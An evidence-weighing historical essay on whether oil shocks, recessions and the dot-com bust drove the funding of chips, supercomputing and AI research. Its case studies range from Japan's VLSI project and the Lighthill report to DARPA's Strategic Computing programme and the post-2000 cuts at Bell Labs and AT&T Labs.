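Expensive oil also redirected money, and people often credit it with Japan's rise in the chip industry. If the oil price was the main cause of a new programme, there should be no sign of the programme before October 1973. If oil money kept the programme going, it should have struggled after prices began to fall in 1980 and have collapsed by 1986.

Japan has almost no oil, and its economy shrank in 1974. Oil refining, petrochemicals and other energy-intensive industries did badly after both shocks, according to *Keynotes of the Japanese Economy and Trade Policy in the 1980s*, part of an official history of Japanese policy. In 1980 an advisory council to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which steered industrial policy, proposed building the economy around advanced technology and named a new generation of computers among the promising industries.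 But the ministry's advisers had written a report on "knowledge-intensive" industry in 1971, two years before the embargo.

The best-known result of Japan's policy was the VLSI (very-large-scale integration) project of 1976–80, which aimed to put huge numbers of transistors on one chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi and Toshiba took part, and CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* also lists the telephone company NTT. The companies ran a joint laboratory for basic manufacturing technology that they would all need. Smaller groups did more applied work in two other laboratories, which made it easier for rivals to cooperate without revealing their product plans. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan describes the goal as a prototype 1-megabit DRAM within five years, along with the equipment and manufacturing process to make it.

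The project's cost is uncertain. CSIS says the government put in $300 million, while the museum gives the investment in the project as 110 billion yen, roughly $370 million at the time. Together, these figures would put the government's share at about four fifths, but they may cover different things, so they are only a rough guide to the project's size.

The project's immediate trigger was probably IBM. Kosuke Okuyama, the president of the Japanese chip company Floadia, describes how news arrived in 1974 of IBM's "Future System", a plan for large computers that would use 1-megabit memory chips by about 1980. Japanese companies were just starting on 16 kilobits. At three years for each generation, they had a long way to go:

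16 kilobits → 64 → 256 → 1 megabit = 4 generations × 3 years = 12 years

Japanese chipmakers would have reached 1 megabit in about 1988, far too late for their computers to compete with IBM's. Okuyama compares the alarm to the arrival of the American warships that forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Japan also fully opened its market to foreign chips in 1974, under American pressure, which gave its chipmakers another reason to worry.

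Japan responded to the oil shock directly with energy research. *Nation Based on Science*, from Japan Industry News, reports that the ministry set up the Sunshine project to develop alternatives such as solar power and the Moonlight project to save energy. Expensive oil probably strengthened the case for electronics by making heavy industry less attractive, but it explains little about when the VLSI project began or what it was meant to build.

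### Fusion money and the Livermore supercomputers

U.S. research spending had been falling relative to national output for years when the oil shock arrived. It fell by 27 percent on that measure between 1964 and 1976, largely because the government cut defence and space research, according to a 1978 U.S. Senate hearing. Energy research was an exception to the decline.

One beneficiary was fusion research, which aims to produce power by joining hydrogen atoms in a hot, electrically charged gas called a plasma. The federal fusion budget rose from $20 million to $70 million in a couple of years and reached about $500 million in 1980, according to *How an Oil Crisis Jumpstarted a Supercomputing Revolution*, a history by NERSC, the US government computing centre that grew out of the fusion programme. Alvin Trivelpiece, who ran fusion research at the Atomic Energy Commission, told NERSC that the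 expansion would not have happened without the oil embargo.

In *Al Trivelpiece on the Origins of NERSC*, Trivelpiece (2014) recalls that a review recommended a fusion computer centre in April 1973, months before the oil embargo. A panel then found that the whole American fusion programme had only as much computing power as a single CDC 6600, a machine from the 1960s. The programme needed several of the much faster CDC 7600s but could not afford them. Trivelpiece proposed putting one fast machine in one laboratory and connecting the other laboratories to it by telecommunications lines. Experts told him this would not work, perhaps because each laboratory wanted its own computer.

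The centre opened at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California in July 1974 with a borrowed 6600. It added a 7600 in September 1975 and a Cray-1, four times as fast as the 7600, in May 1978. NERSC puts the Cray's price at about $8 million, which was two fifths of the annual fusion budget before the embargo but less than 2 percent of the 1980 fusion budget.

The oil shock therefore seems to explain how large the centre became better than why it was founded. Trivelpiece does not mention the embargo in his written account. He gives much of the credit for the centre's first funding to the commission's controller, Johnny Abbadessa, who liked the idea of many sites sharing a computer and defended it to the White House budget office.

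The centre also kept running after oil prices fell. In the early 1980s Trivelpiece became head of energy research at the Department of Energy and gave 5 percent of the computer time to scientists outside fusion, which caused an uproar. By the end of the decade they were using nearly a third of it. Early users of the centre founded the San Diego Supercomputer Center, and the National Science Foundation's other centres also copied the Livermore model, according to Berkeley Lab, which now runs NERSC.

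Energy money could also draw engineers away from chips. Jack Kilby, who co-invented the integrated circuit, spent part of the 1970s at the chipmaker Texas Instruments working on a home solar power system. According to *Spillovers from Oil Firms to U.S. Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Mody, 2022), the company and the Department of Energy together put more than $100 million, in 2022 dollars, into the project. When the oil price began to fall in 1980, the system looked less attractive to buyers. Texas Instruments sought money from oil companies and Saudi princes, found none, and cancelled the project in 1983.

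### Exxon and Zilog

Oil companies were paying for computing long before 1973 because they needed it to find oil. Explorers set off small explosions and record the echoes from underground rock, and turning those echoes into a map takes a lot of calculation. In the 1950s, oil firms funded students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who did these calculations on Whirlwind, one of the first real-time digital computers. Texas Instruments began as an oil exploration company, and Mobil and Texaco helped pay for a computer it introduced in 1962.

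After 1973, oil companies had much more money to invest. Mody argues that they needed somewhere to put their windfall profits, and that computing offered good returns. They spend less than 1 percent of their revenue on research, but they are so large that an investment they consider small could transform a start-up.

Zilog was one such start-up. Its founder, Federico Faggin, had led the work on Intel's first microprocessor and left the company on 31 October 1974, during the chip slump, with no business plan or funding. He and his partner, Ralph Ungermann, lived at first on consulting work. According to EEJournal, a newspaper article about their plans caught the attention of a partner at Exxon Enterprises, the oil company's investment arm. Exxon's money let Zilog design chips during a recession, while it had nothing to sell. Its Z80 processor went into the TRS-80, an early home computer, and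 the Computer History Museum's *Zilog, Inc* calls it the best-selling processor in the world.

Exxon set up its investment arm in 1964, before the oil shock, but higher profits probably led it to invest more. Exxon bought into about twenty other computing businesses, with products ranging from printers to speech recognition. In the early 1980s, it tried to combine these products into an office system built around a Zilog chip.

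Exxon stopped the money for reasons that had little to do with oil. It let Zilog run itself through the late 1970s, and critics said the company wasted millions on technology without a solid business plan, according to Encyclopedia.com's company history *Zilog, Inc*. When Zilog fell behind other chipmakers, Exxon took more control and pushed it towards computers for factories. Ungermann left in 1979 and Faggin a year later. Oil prices were soaring in 1979, so a shortage of cash cannot explain why Exxon lost patience. It gave up on the office system in 1984, after oil prices had begun to slide but before they collapsed.

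Some of the research was useful to others later. James and Janet Baker worked at one of Exxon's speech companies before developing the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. Exxon's work on batteries for electric cars, a more direct response to expensive oil, contributed to the lithium-ion batteries in portable computers and phones.

### Schlumberger, Fairchild and an AI laboratory

Schlumberger, which lowers instruments into oil wells to measure the surrounding rock, benefited from the search for new oil, and its profit rose 31 percent in 1979, to $658 million. That year it bought Fairchild, which had developed one of the first integrated circuits, for $425 million, according to Mergr's *Schlumberger Acquires Fairchild Semiconductor International*. It invested another $45 million in Fairchild within six months.

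Jean Riboud, chairman of the oil-services company Schlumberger, told shareholders that a tenfold rise in the price of oil and a 25-fold fall in the price of computer memory had shaped the company's decade. He wrote that cheap chips would provide "abundant and cheap intellectual power", much as coal and oil had once provided physical power.

Mody argues that diversification, which historians often give as the reason for the purchase, is only part of the explanation because it does not show why oil companies chose computing. Schlumberger was using more and more chips in its own work. By the end of 1979 it had 400 computerised laboratories analysing data at oil wells, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

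Diversification explains the AI laboratory even less well. Schlumberger staffed Fairchild's research laboratory with leading researchers from Stanford University and the research institute SRI, including Peter Hart, a former director of SRI's AI centre. Other oil companies moved into AI in the 1980s too. BP and Shell worked with a British AI start-up, and Amoco bought a company founded by the Stanford AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum. These companies all had large amounts of data that few experts could interpret, so AI that could imitate those experts would have been valuable. Their investments gave AI researchers employers that did not depend on the government programmes that had cut AI funding in the 1970s.

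In 1985 the Fairchild laboratory became Schlumberger Palo Alto Research, according to a timeline in Electronic Design. Two years later, according to Tech Monitor, Schlumberger agreed to sell Fairchild to a rival, National Semiconductor, for about $122 million in shares and warrants, and expected to report a loss of about $220 million on the deal. The sale left out some of the business, including the division that made chip-testing equipment, so the sale price is not strictly comparable with what Schlumberger had paid for Fairchild.

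The fall in the oil price was one reason for Schlumberger to sell Fairchild. Mody describes oil companies in 1986 as badly short of the cash they had been putting into computing, and adds that shareholders were pressing companies to drop long-term investments outside their main business. But memory-chip makers had also just been through a severe slump in 1985, which would have made Fairchild less valuable even if oil had stayed expensive. Because both of Schlumberger's main markets were in trouble, it is impossible to tell from the sale how much of the retreat was due to oil.

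## Were the AI winters caused by economic downturns?

Economic downturns explain little about either AI winter. AI research depended on government money. Federal funds covered the vast majority of computing research at American universities, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999), and most federal money for AI came from one agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, called ARPA until 1972). A recession could therefore seriously harm AI research mainly by changing the decisions of a few officials. Those officials mostly cut funding for other reasons, and several of their decisions came before the recessions that people now associate with them.

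EA Forum's *AI winter* summarises the usual explanation for the first winter, from 1974 to 1980: slow progress in speech recognition, the British government's withdrawal from most university AI research, and cuts at DARPA. The second, from 1987 to 1993, is usually attributed to the collapse of the market for computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI, and to disappointment with expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Neither explanation includes a recession, but the winters overlapped with the recessions of 1973–75 and 1990–91, so it is easy to assume a connection.

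### The first winter began before the oil shock

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The US Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment, limiting military support for basic research |
| 1970 | DARPA's funding begins a six-year fall in constant dollars |
| September 1971 | Britain's Science Research Council approaches James Lighthill about a review of AI |
| July 1972 | Date on Lighthill's report, which the council publishes the following year |
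| October 1973 | Arab oil embargo |
| November 1973–March 1975 | US recession |
| 1973–74 | Usual date for DARPA's cuts to university AI research |
| 1975 | George Heilmeier becomes director of DARPA |
| 1976 | DARPA's speech recognition programme ends |

Senator Mike Mansfield wanted to rein in the Defense Department during the Vietnam War. His amendment allowed it to pay only for basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept the rules it had written to comply (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). Larry Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office at the time, recalled that requests to Congress for AI money had to put more emphasis on the work's possible impact and less on theory.

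DARPA's funding fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 in constant dollars, and in 1979 it was still below its 1970 level. Funding had already been falling for three years when the oil embargo began. Recession is a weaker explanation than it seems even for the cuts of 1973–74. The government's 1974 budget year started in July 1973, so officials had drawn up that budget while oil was cheap and the economy was growing.

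The size of the AI cuts is also unclear. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) says that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not stop "or even diminish much". But DARPA started asking their laboratories for more interim reports and tangible results.

The economy made things worse most clearly through inflation. Heilmeier held the budget of DARPA's computing office roughly flat from 1975 to 1977. US consumer prices rose by about 13 percent over that period, partly because of expensive oil, so the same budget bought about 11 percent less.

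Heilmeier also changed what the money was for. In the early 1970s the computing office spent about 60 percent of its funds on basic research and 40 percent on applied research. By the end of his tenure, the shares had roughly reversed. He complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He paid for a simulated naval command centre and the development of Lisp computers, but drastically cut speech research. Theory researchers could lose their funding in such a shift even if the total stayed the same.

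The demand for military relevance therefore best explains what happened in the United States. It came early enough and accounts for the move from basic to applied work. It cannot explain the British cuts, because the main funder there was a civilian research council.

### What Lighthill was asked to do

Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked in AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), he promised only to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading its literature. He later charged the council for 39 days of work, at £12.60 a day.

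His report divided AI into automation for industry, computer models of the brain, and attempts to join the two, above all by building robots. He saw useful results in automation and value in the brain models, but he doubted that a general science of machine intelligence would come from joining them. One of his main technical objections was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose that a program has ten options at every step. To look six steps ahead, it has to check a million sequences:

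10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000,000

A computer ten times as fast gets only one step further, so faster machines alone would never turn a program that stacked toy blocks into one that could handle an ordinary room.

AI researchers had promised far more than they delivered. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, predicted that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation within 25 years. During the 1970s, computer scientists showed that many central problems in AI belonged to a class that no known method could always solve quickly. This is the strongest evidence for the view that AI lost support because researchers had failed to keep their promises.

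The historian Jon Agar, who later went through Lighthill's letters, argues in *What is science for?* (2020) that Lighthill's criticism came from his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also shows that the council steered Lighthill before he began, although it presented the report as independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Lighthill wrote in 1982 that his report had helped Edinburgh's AI work to flourish while Michie moved to the sidelines.

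Lighthill's preference for practical work is only part of the explanation. As Agar acknowledges, Michie ran large projects with industrial uses in mind and helped start a company that sold the laboratory's software. Lighthill usually admired such links with industry, so the quarrels at Edinburgh may have mattered as much as his principles.

Experts disagreed at the time about whether Lighthill was wrong, and the steer does not show that he was. Michie called him unqualified and too hasty. The American AI pioneer McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, rejected the way Lighthill had divided up the field. But the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill's conclusions. So did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, though he thought Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software.

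All of this was under way before the oil shock. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere had written to the council's chairman about the report by June 1973, four months before the embargo.

### Was there a first winter at all?

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the 1970s. Haigh thinks the idea of a winter reflects the memories of researchers at a few elite laboratories, who gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

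Haigh's figures are good evidence that interest in AI grew, but weak evidence about funding. According to Haigh himself, DARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. Because funding was so concentrated, the total could have fallen even as thousands of people elsewhere took up the subject. Haigh has since allowed for this, telling the podcast network TWiT that the elite laboratories went through a funding "frost".

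But if the National Research Council is right that DARPA's funding for the main laboratories hardly fell, even "frost" may be too strong a word for what happened to their total funding. AI researchers in the 1970s seem to have faced stricter conditions more than a collapse in funding, although robotics, speech and parts of British research did lose money. Nobody seems to have published a full series of AI spending for the decade in constant dollars, so the size of any overall fall remains uncertain.

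### The money came back during a recession

The early 1980s are evidence against the idea that recessions caused AI winters. The US recession of 1981–82 was the deepest since the 1930s, yet several governments planned large increases in AI spending during it or soon afterwards.

Japan moved first, when its Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project in October 1981 to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers. The ministry defined the earlier generations by their hardware, from vacuum tubes to chips with tens of thousands of transistors, but the fifth was supposed to be intelligent. The plans included computers that people could talk to in ordinary language.

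Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher who helped invent expert systems, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He wanted a national programme for AI on the scale of the space shuttle. He also had a financial interest, since he had co-founded three companies in the field. Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* calls Feigenbaum's campaign hugely successful.

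Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, wrote the first draft of America's Strategic Computing programme in September 1982, two months before the recession ended. DARPA published the plan in October 1983 and spent an extra $1 billion on the programme over the next ten years. The plan was to improve chips, computers and AI software together, and to demonstrate the results in a self-driving army vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval commanders. Roland and Shiman trace the programme to fear of Japan, Ronald Reagan's military build-up, Kahn's belief that the technology was ready, and the salesmanship of DARPA's director, Robert Cooper.

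Britain set up the Alvey programme, which supported joint computing research by companies and universities. British opinion on AI was changing too. Needham, who had sided with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a report in October 1982 that recommended significantly upgrading AI staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Lighthill objected that AI ought to be helping British industry, which was not prospering. In his view, a weak economy was a reason to do more applied AI.

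These programmes suggest that AI funding doesn't depend only on the state of the economy. Tax revenue was weak in the early 1980s, but politicians feared losing whole industries to Japan, and that fear helped AI researchers more than a healthy budget would have.

### Cheaper computers and disappointing software

Lisp programs constantly create and discard small pieces of data, which the ordinary computers of the 1970s handled slowly. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to do this quickly, and the market boomed along with expert systems. Then ordinary workstations, especially those of Sun Microsystems, became fast enough to run similar software for less money. Sun could sell the same machine to engineers of every kind, while Lisp computers appealed only to people working on AI.

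Histories usually date the collapse of the Lisp computer market to 1987, the year of the stock market crash. But the crash came on 19 October, and Roland and Shiman describe the collapse as one of the troubles AI already had when DARPA's computing office changed leadership that autumn. The crash also didn't start a recession, and the US economy kept growing until July 1990.

Competition from ordinary computers is a good explanation for the failure of Lisp machines but a poor one for the rest of the winter, since cheaper hardware should have made AI software easier to sell. The software was also hard to maintain. The computer maker DEC had an expert system called XCON that turned customers' orders into lists of the right parts. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But the rules had to be revised whenever products changed, and by 1989 DEC had 59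 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, and many that adopted expert systems to replace scarce experts found they had to hire new experts to maintain them.

Two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, won Strategic Computing contracts to build a universal expert system, a program that could work in any field once loaded with the right rules. DARPA planned systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. By 1987 Teknowledge's chief scientist described a goal of 10,000 rules, and in 1992 he made no prediction about speed. General Motors, an investor in Teknowledge, wanted its expert systems written in C, an ordinary programming language, but Teknowledge's DARPA contract did not pay for the conversion from Lisp.

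AI researchers saw the danger of an AI winter well before the stock market crash. At a conference in 1984, when funding was plentiful, Drew McDermott of Yale described a "worst case scenario" in which Strategic Computing failed, Japan gave up, every start-up went under and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He expected exaggerated hopes to cause this, and his scenario did not depend on a recession.

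The crash probably made investors more cautious, which would have hurt start-ups with few sales. But Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were already struggling to deliver products on the schedule their investors expected. At most, the crash seems to have added to their problems.

### Who cut Strategic Computing?

The table shows annual spending in millions of 1988 dollars, adjusted using US consumer prices. The original figures come from Roland and Shiman and from the National Research Council. Strategic Computing also paid for chips and computers, so only part of its budget went to AI.

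| Year | Strategic Computing | Other federal AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | no figure | 64 |
| 1985 | 75 | 103 |
| 1986 | 125 | 147 |
| 1987 | 107 | 172 |
| 1988 | 132 | 159 |
| 1990 | under 91 | no figure |

Strategic Computing had its largest budget in 1988, after the second AI winter had supposedly begun. Funding for other federal AI research fell by about 7 percent that year but was still more than twice its 1984 level. DARPA's funding for basic AI research fell by 21 percent, while civilian agencies increased theirs.

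The first serious cuts came in 1986, when the economy was growing. Congress was worried about budget deficits after years of military expansion, and in December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts. Reagan exempted military pay and the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile defence programme, so other defence research had to absorb their share of the cuts. Between January and July 1986, the combined budget of DARPA's two computing offices dropped from $244.5 million to $169.4 million.

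This is the best case that general budget pressure helped cause the second winter, but the main cuts were not to AI. Before adjusting for inflation, Strategic Computing's AI budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986 and recovered to $22.9 million the next year. The budget for new kinds of computers fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, and then to $20.7 million.

The deeper AI cuts came after Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over the computing office in autumn 1987. Schwartz thought that AI was possible in theory, but that its methods did not yet work on large problems and more money would not produce the missing ideas. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. On a visit to Carnegie Mellon, he heard a half-hour account of three years of progress and said he saw no new ideas.

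The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, a drop of about 40 percent after inflation. Schwartz moved some of the savings to parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, because he thought parallel computing was making progress and most of AI was not. A general shortage of money would not have made him favour one field over another. Tight budgets gave him a reason to choose, but in this case AI's failure to meet expectations explains the cuts better than the economy does.

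The recession of 1990–91 came too late to have caused any of this. DARPA had decided to restore much of the funding for its basic AI programme in 1991, after one of Schwartz's managers, Robert Simpson, listed more than 80 AI systems that were in use or had working prototypes. The budget that included this research then fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, while the economy was growing. That budget also covered other computing work, so it is only a rough guide to AI funding.

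### What stopped and what survived

Speech recognition research went through both winters. In 1971, DARPA began a five-year programme, at $3 million a year, to build a system that could understand sentences drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But DARPA and the researchers had not agreed in advance how to test the systems, and in the dispute that followed, DARPA refused to fund a second stage.

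Speech recognition research moved to industry. James and Janet Baker took their statistical method from Carnegie Mellon to IBM in 1975, and later to Exxon's speech company. DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, and this time it decided on the tests beforehand. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words of continuous speech with 95 percent accuracy, though it took ten times as long to process the words as the speaker took to say them. Schwartz increased funding for speech research while he was cutting funding for most of AI.

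Robotics had a harder time in the 1970s. The research institute SRI, which had built a mobile robot called Shakey that planned its own actions, suffered when DARPA moved money out of robotics. Peter Hart, one of SRI's leading researchers, turned to expert systems for finding minerals before joining Schlumberger. The planning methods developed for Shakey remained in use.

DARPA gave up on its self-driving army vehicle at the end of 1987, but it kept paying for a smaller one at Carnegie Mellon called NavLab, which became a basis for later work on self-driving cars. No one built a universal expert system, and Teknowledge and IntelliCorp survived by going back to custom work for individual clients. Expert systems did better at narrow tasks. One that Strategic Computing developed for the US Navy could do a job in 90 minutes that took the Pacific Fleet's staff 15 hours.

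Schwartz also started small programmes in machine learning and in neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain and learn from examples. Mainstream AI had largely dismissed neural networks, and their researchers often called their field machine learning or pattern recognition. Figures for "AI" funding during the second winter therefore probably leave out some of the research that led to today's AI systems.

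## What did the dot-com bust do to computing research?

American companies cut their research more sharply after the dot-com bust than after either oil shock. Many young companies had been paying their researchers with money from selling shares, and most of that money disappeared within two years. *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007) tracks the index of the Nasdaq, the exchange where most young technology companies sell their shares. The index was 1,574 at the start of 1998, briefly passed 5,000 in 2000 and fell to about 1,100 by August 2002.

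The bust also hurt people who had never depended on share sales. The telephone industry collapsed at about the same time, and its two best-known laboratories lost about half or more of their researchers. The number of new students in American computer science departments fell by half.

### The fall of 2002

Companies did $198.5 billion of research in the United States in 2001 and $190.8 billion in 2002, according to the National Science Foundation. After adjusting for inflation, research fell by $8.9 billion, or 4.9 percent, the largest fall in dollars since the survey began in 1953. Unlike the 1970 fall, it came mainly from companies cutting their own funding, which accounted for $7.2 billion of the $7.7 billion drop before inflation adjustment.

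Manufacturers' research spending fell by 11.7 percent in constant dollars, while spending in other industries rose by 4 percent, according to SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy. But each company in the survey is classified under a single industry, the one where it pays the most wages. A computer maker that does $1 billion of research might pay 55 percent of its wages in factories and 45 percent in services. If it closes a factory and the shares reverse, the whole $1 billion is counted under services instead of manufacturing, even though no researcher has changed jobs. Many manufacturers were closing factories in 2002, so the split between industries is less reliable than the total.

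The foundation also redesigned its sample that year, which makes the comparison with 2001 less certain. The later revised series still shows a 5.6 percent fall in business-funded research, so the redesign is unlikely to explain the decline.

Total American research spending fell for only one year, according to the foundation's chapter *Research and Development*, and growth picked up in 2003 and 2004. Business funding took longer to recover than the total, which also includes government money. That money was shifting towards defence after the September 2001 attacks.

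### Research paid for with shares

Before the bust, companies were raising their research budgets quickly. *The Boom in Industry Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reported a forecast that industry would spend 10.5 percent more in 2000 than in 1999.

Brown and Petersen asked how much of this growth depended on the stock market. They studied six American industries: drugs, computers, communications equipment, electronic components, measuring instruments and medical instruments. Between 1970 and 2004, 1,931 companies in these industries went public. The typical company was about six years old, had around 80 employees and owed almost nothing. Over the next five years, these companies raised on average more than twice as much from new share sales as they earned in cash flow. By 2000 they did about a quarter of the research at American listed companies.

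The table compares them with companies in the same industries that already had public shareholders in 1970. The research figures are averages.

| | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sold by newer companies, billions of 2000 dollars | 8.5 | 45.3 | 7.9 |
| Research as a share of assets, newer companies | 22.9% | 34.8% | 20.4% |
| Research as a share of assets, older companies | 9.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

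Brown and Petersen estimate that each extra dollar a newer company raised from shares led to about 15 cents more research in the same year. Between 2000 and 2002, average share sales fell from 112.4 to 16.1 percent of these companies' assets, a drop of 96.3 percentage points. The estimate therefore predicts a fall in research of

96.3 × 0.15 = 14.4 percentage points

The actual fall was also 14.4 points, from 34.8 to 20.4 percent. This match is partly luck, because an estimate based only on 1997 to 2002 gives about 18 cents per dollar, which would predict a fall of 17 points.

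A company might also sell shares because it already plans to do more research, in which case the share sale didn't cause the research. To reduce this problem, Brown and Petersen predicted each company's share sales from its accounts from three and four years earlier. They also allowed for changes that affected a whole industry in a given year. The older companies are further evidence that money mattered, since a general loss of technical opportunities should have hurt their research too. But newer companies may have had different customers. A maker of internet equipment could lose most of its buyers in 2001 while an older rival kept selling to banks.

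Research as a share of assets can also fall without any cut to research. A company that sold a lot of shares in 2000 began 2001 with extra cash, which counted as an asset, so its ratio would fall even if it kept the same researchers. The figures are therefore better evidence that there was a boom and bust in research than of how large they were.

In a 2009 paper that covers 1990 to 2004 and adds software to the six industries, Brown and colleagues calculate that changes in the supply of finance can explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s. Young companies in their sample, meaning those in their first 15 years on the stock market, spent 19.4 percent of their assets on research each year, compared with 9.8 percent at mature ones.

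A stock market boom evidently does not pay for research everywhere, even when young companies can sell plenty of shares. Martinsson's *Equity Financing and Innovation* (2009) covers about 700 listed technology companies in ten European countries from 1995 to 2004. In Britain, research at newly listed companies rose and fell with their share sales, much as it did in the United States. New companies on the Continent also had a boom in share sales, which fell from 70 percent of assets at the peak to 9 percent in 2001. But Martinsson found no link there between share sales and research, which depended more on cash flow.

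### Bell Labs and AT&T Labs

For decades, profits from AT&T's telephone monopoly funded Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. A court broke up the monopoly in 1984. When AT&T split again in the mid-1990s, most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, a new company that made telephone equipment. AT&T kept some of the computer scientists, mathematicians and speech experts for a new laboratory of its own, AT&T Labs.

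Lucent grew quickly during the boom and then lost more than $28 billion in two years. Berman (2003), in *At Bell Labs, Hard Times Take Toll on Pure Research*, reported that the research budget at Lucent's Bell Labs had fallen from $350 million in the mid-1990s to about $115 million. The research staff had shrunk from about 1,100 to 400. Lucent still had an R&D budget of $2.3 billion, one of the largest in its industry, but only about 5 percent went to the research organisation and most of the rest went to product development.

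The bust did not cause all of these losses. By October 2001 Bell Labs had about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001). Roughly half of the decline came from about 275 scientists who moved to Agere, the chip business that Lucent was spinning off, and another 50 or so who left when Lucent sold its fibre-optics business. Lucent announced the Agere plan in July 2000, eight months before the recession, so that the chip business could sell to Lucent's competitors.

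Agere soon laid off about a third of its workforce, including many of the scientists who had moved there. Lucent's total workforce fell from 155,000 to about 45,000 in two years, but GlobeSt's *More Lucent Job Cuts Will Impact NJ Market* (2002) notes that this drop includes many people who left with businesses that Lucent spun off or sold.

Most of the decline in physics at Bell Labs came before the bust. The lab had 300 to 400 physical scientists in the late 1970s, about 110 a few years before the bust and about 60 in 2001. By 2008 only a few remained in basic physics, according to Physics Today's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008). The end of AT&T's monopoly had removed the steady income that paid for this research, and the bust made a smaller laboratory harder to justify.

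The closure of Lucent's speech research group shows how managers chose what to cut. In spring 2002 they reviewed all 50 of the laboratory's research projects for the first time, ranking them by quality and by usefulness to Lucent. The research director, Jeff Jaffe, thought speech research was fairly mature and its next breakthrough was a long way off. The speech group had already tried to save itself by proposing a system to answer customers' emails and calls, but Jaffe turned this down because it was not research. Lucent closed the group in November. One of its linguists, Chilin Shih, expected to join the University of Illinois, and the physicist she worked with was going to Oxford. Others went to IBM.

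AT&T made its main cut in January 2002, when it let go about 200 scientists, nearly half its core research staff. Its R&D spending fell from $550 million in 1999 to $254 million in 2002, according to The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004). AT&T had bought cable television and wireless businesses during the boom and later got rid of about $100 billion worth of them, so it also lost its reasons to do research in those areas.

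The cuts changed the work of those who stayed. About 80 percent of the laboratory's research had once been aimed at results eight to ten years away, but the new target was 18 to 24 months. Some researchers had to pay their own way to conferences. Peter Shor, who had shown how a quantum computer could break widely used encryption, left for MIT because he felt isolated after so many colleagues had gone.

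AT&T's groups in AI, machine learning, cryptography, algorithms and statistics disappeared or nearly did. Michael Kearns had run an AI and machine-learning group of about 15 people there from 1997 to 2001. In 2005 he told a newspaper by email that many people had considered it the best in the world, or close to it. He put its cost at a little over $2 million a year, about 2 percent of what he thought the whole laboratory had spent on research in its good years.

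Kearns went to the University of Pennsylvania. Ron Brachman, who had started the group, left for DARPA in 2002. Other AT&T researchers went to universities, Microsoft and Google. Some left before the January cuts and some long after, so the layoffs account for only part of the departures. A machine-learning researcher later recalled in Communications of the ACM that the group's members took many months to find new positions.

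Other companies also cut research. IBM laid off about 160 people at its laboratories in New York State and California in June 2002, according to eWeek's *IBM Job Cuts Continue* (2002). Xerox turned its Palo Alto Research Center into a separate company that had to cover its own costs.

### Too many chip factories

Chipmakers entered the bust with far more factory space than they needed. Soon after the September 2001 attacks, George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association told a National Research Council symposium that the industry's worldwide equipment spending had risen from $25 billion to $48 billion in 2000. Most of the excess had gone to foundries, which make chips that other companies design.

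When orders fell, foundries were using only 30 to 40 percent of their capacity, compared with 82 to 84 percent at companies that both designed and made chips. The industry had begun 2001 with about $15 billion of surplus chips, so customers could use up old stock before ordering more, as they had in 1975. In July, world chip revenue was down about 37 percent.

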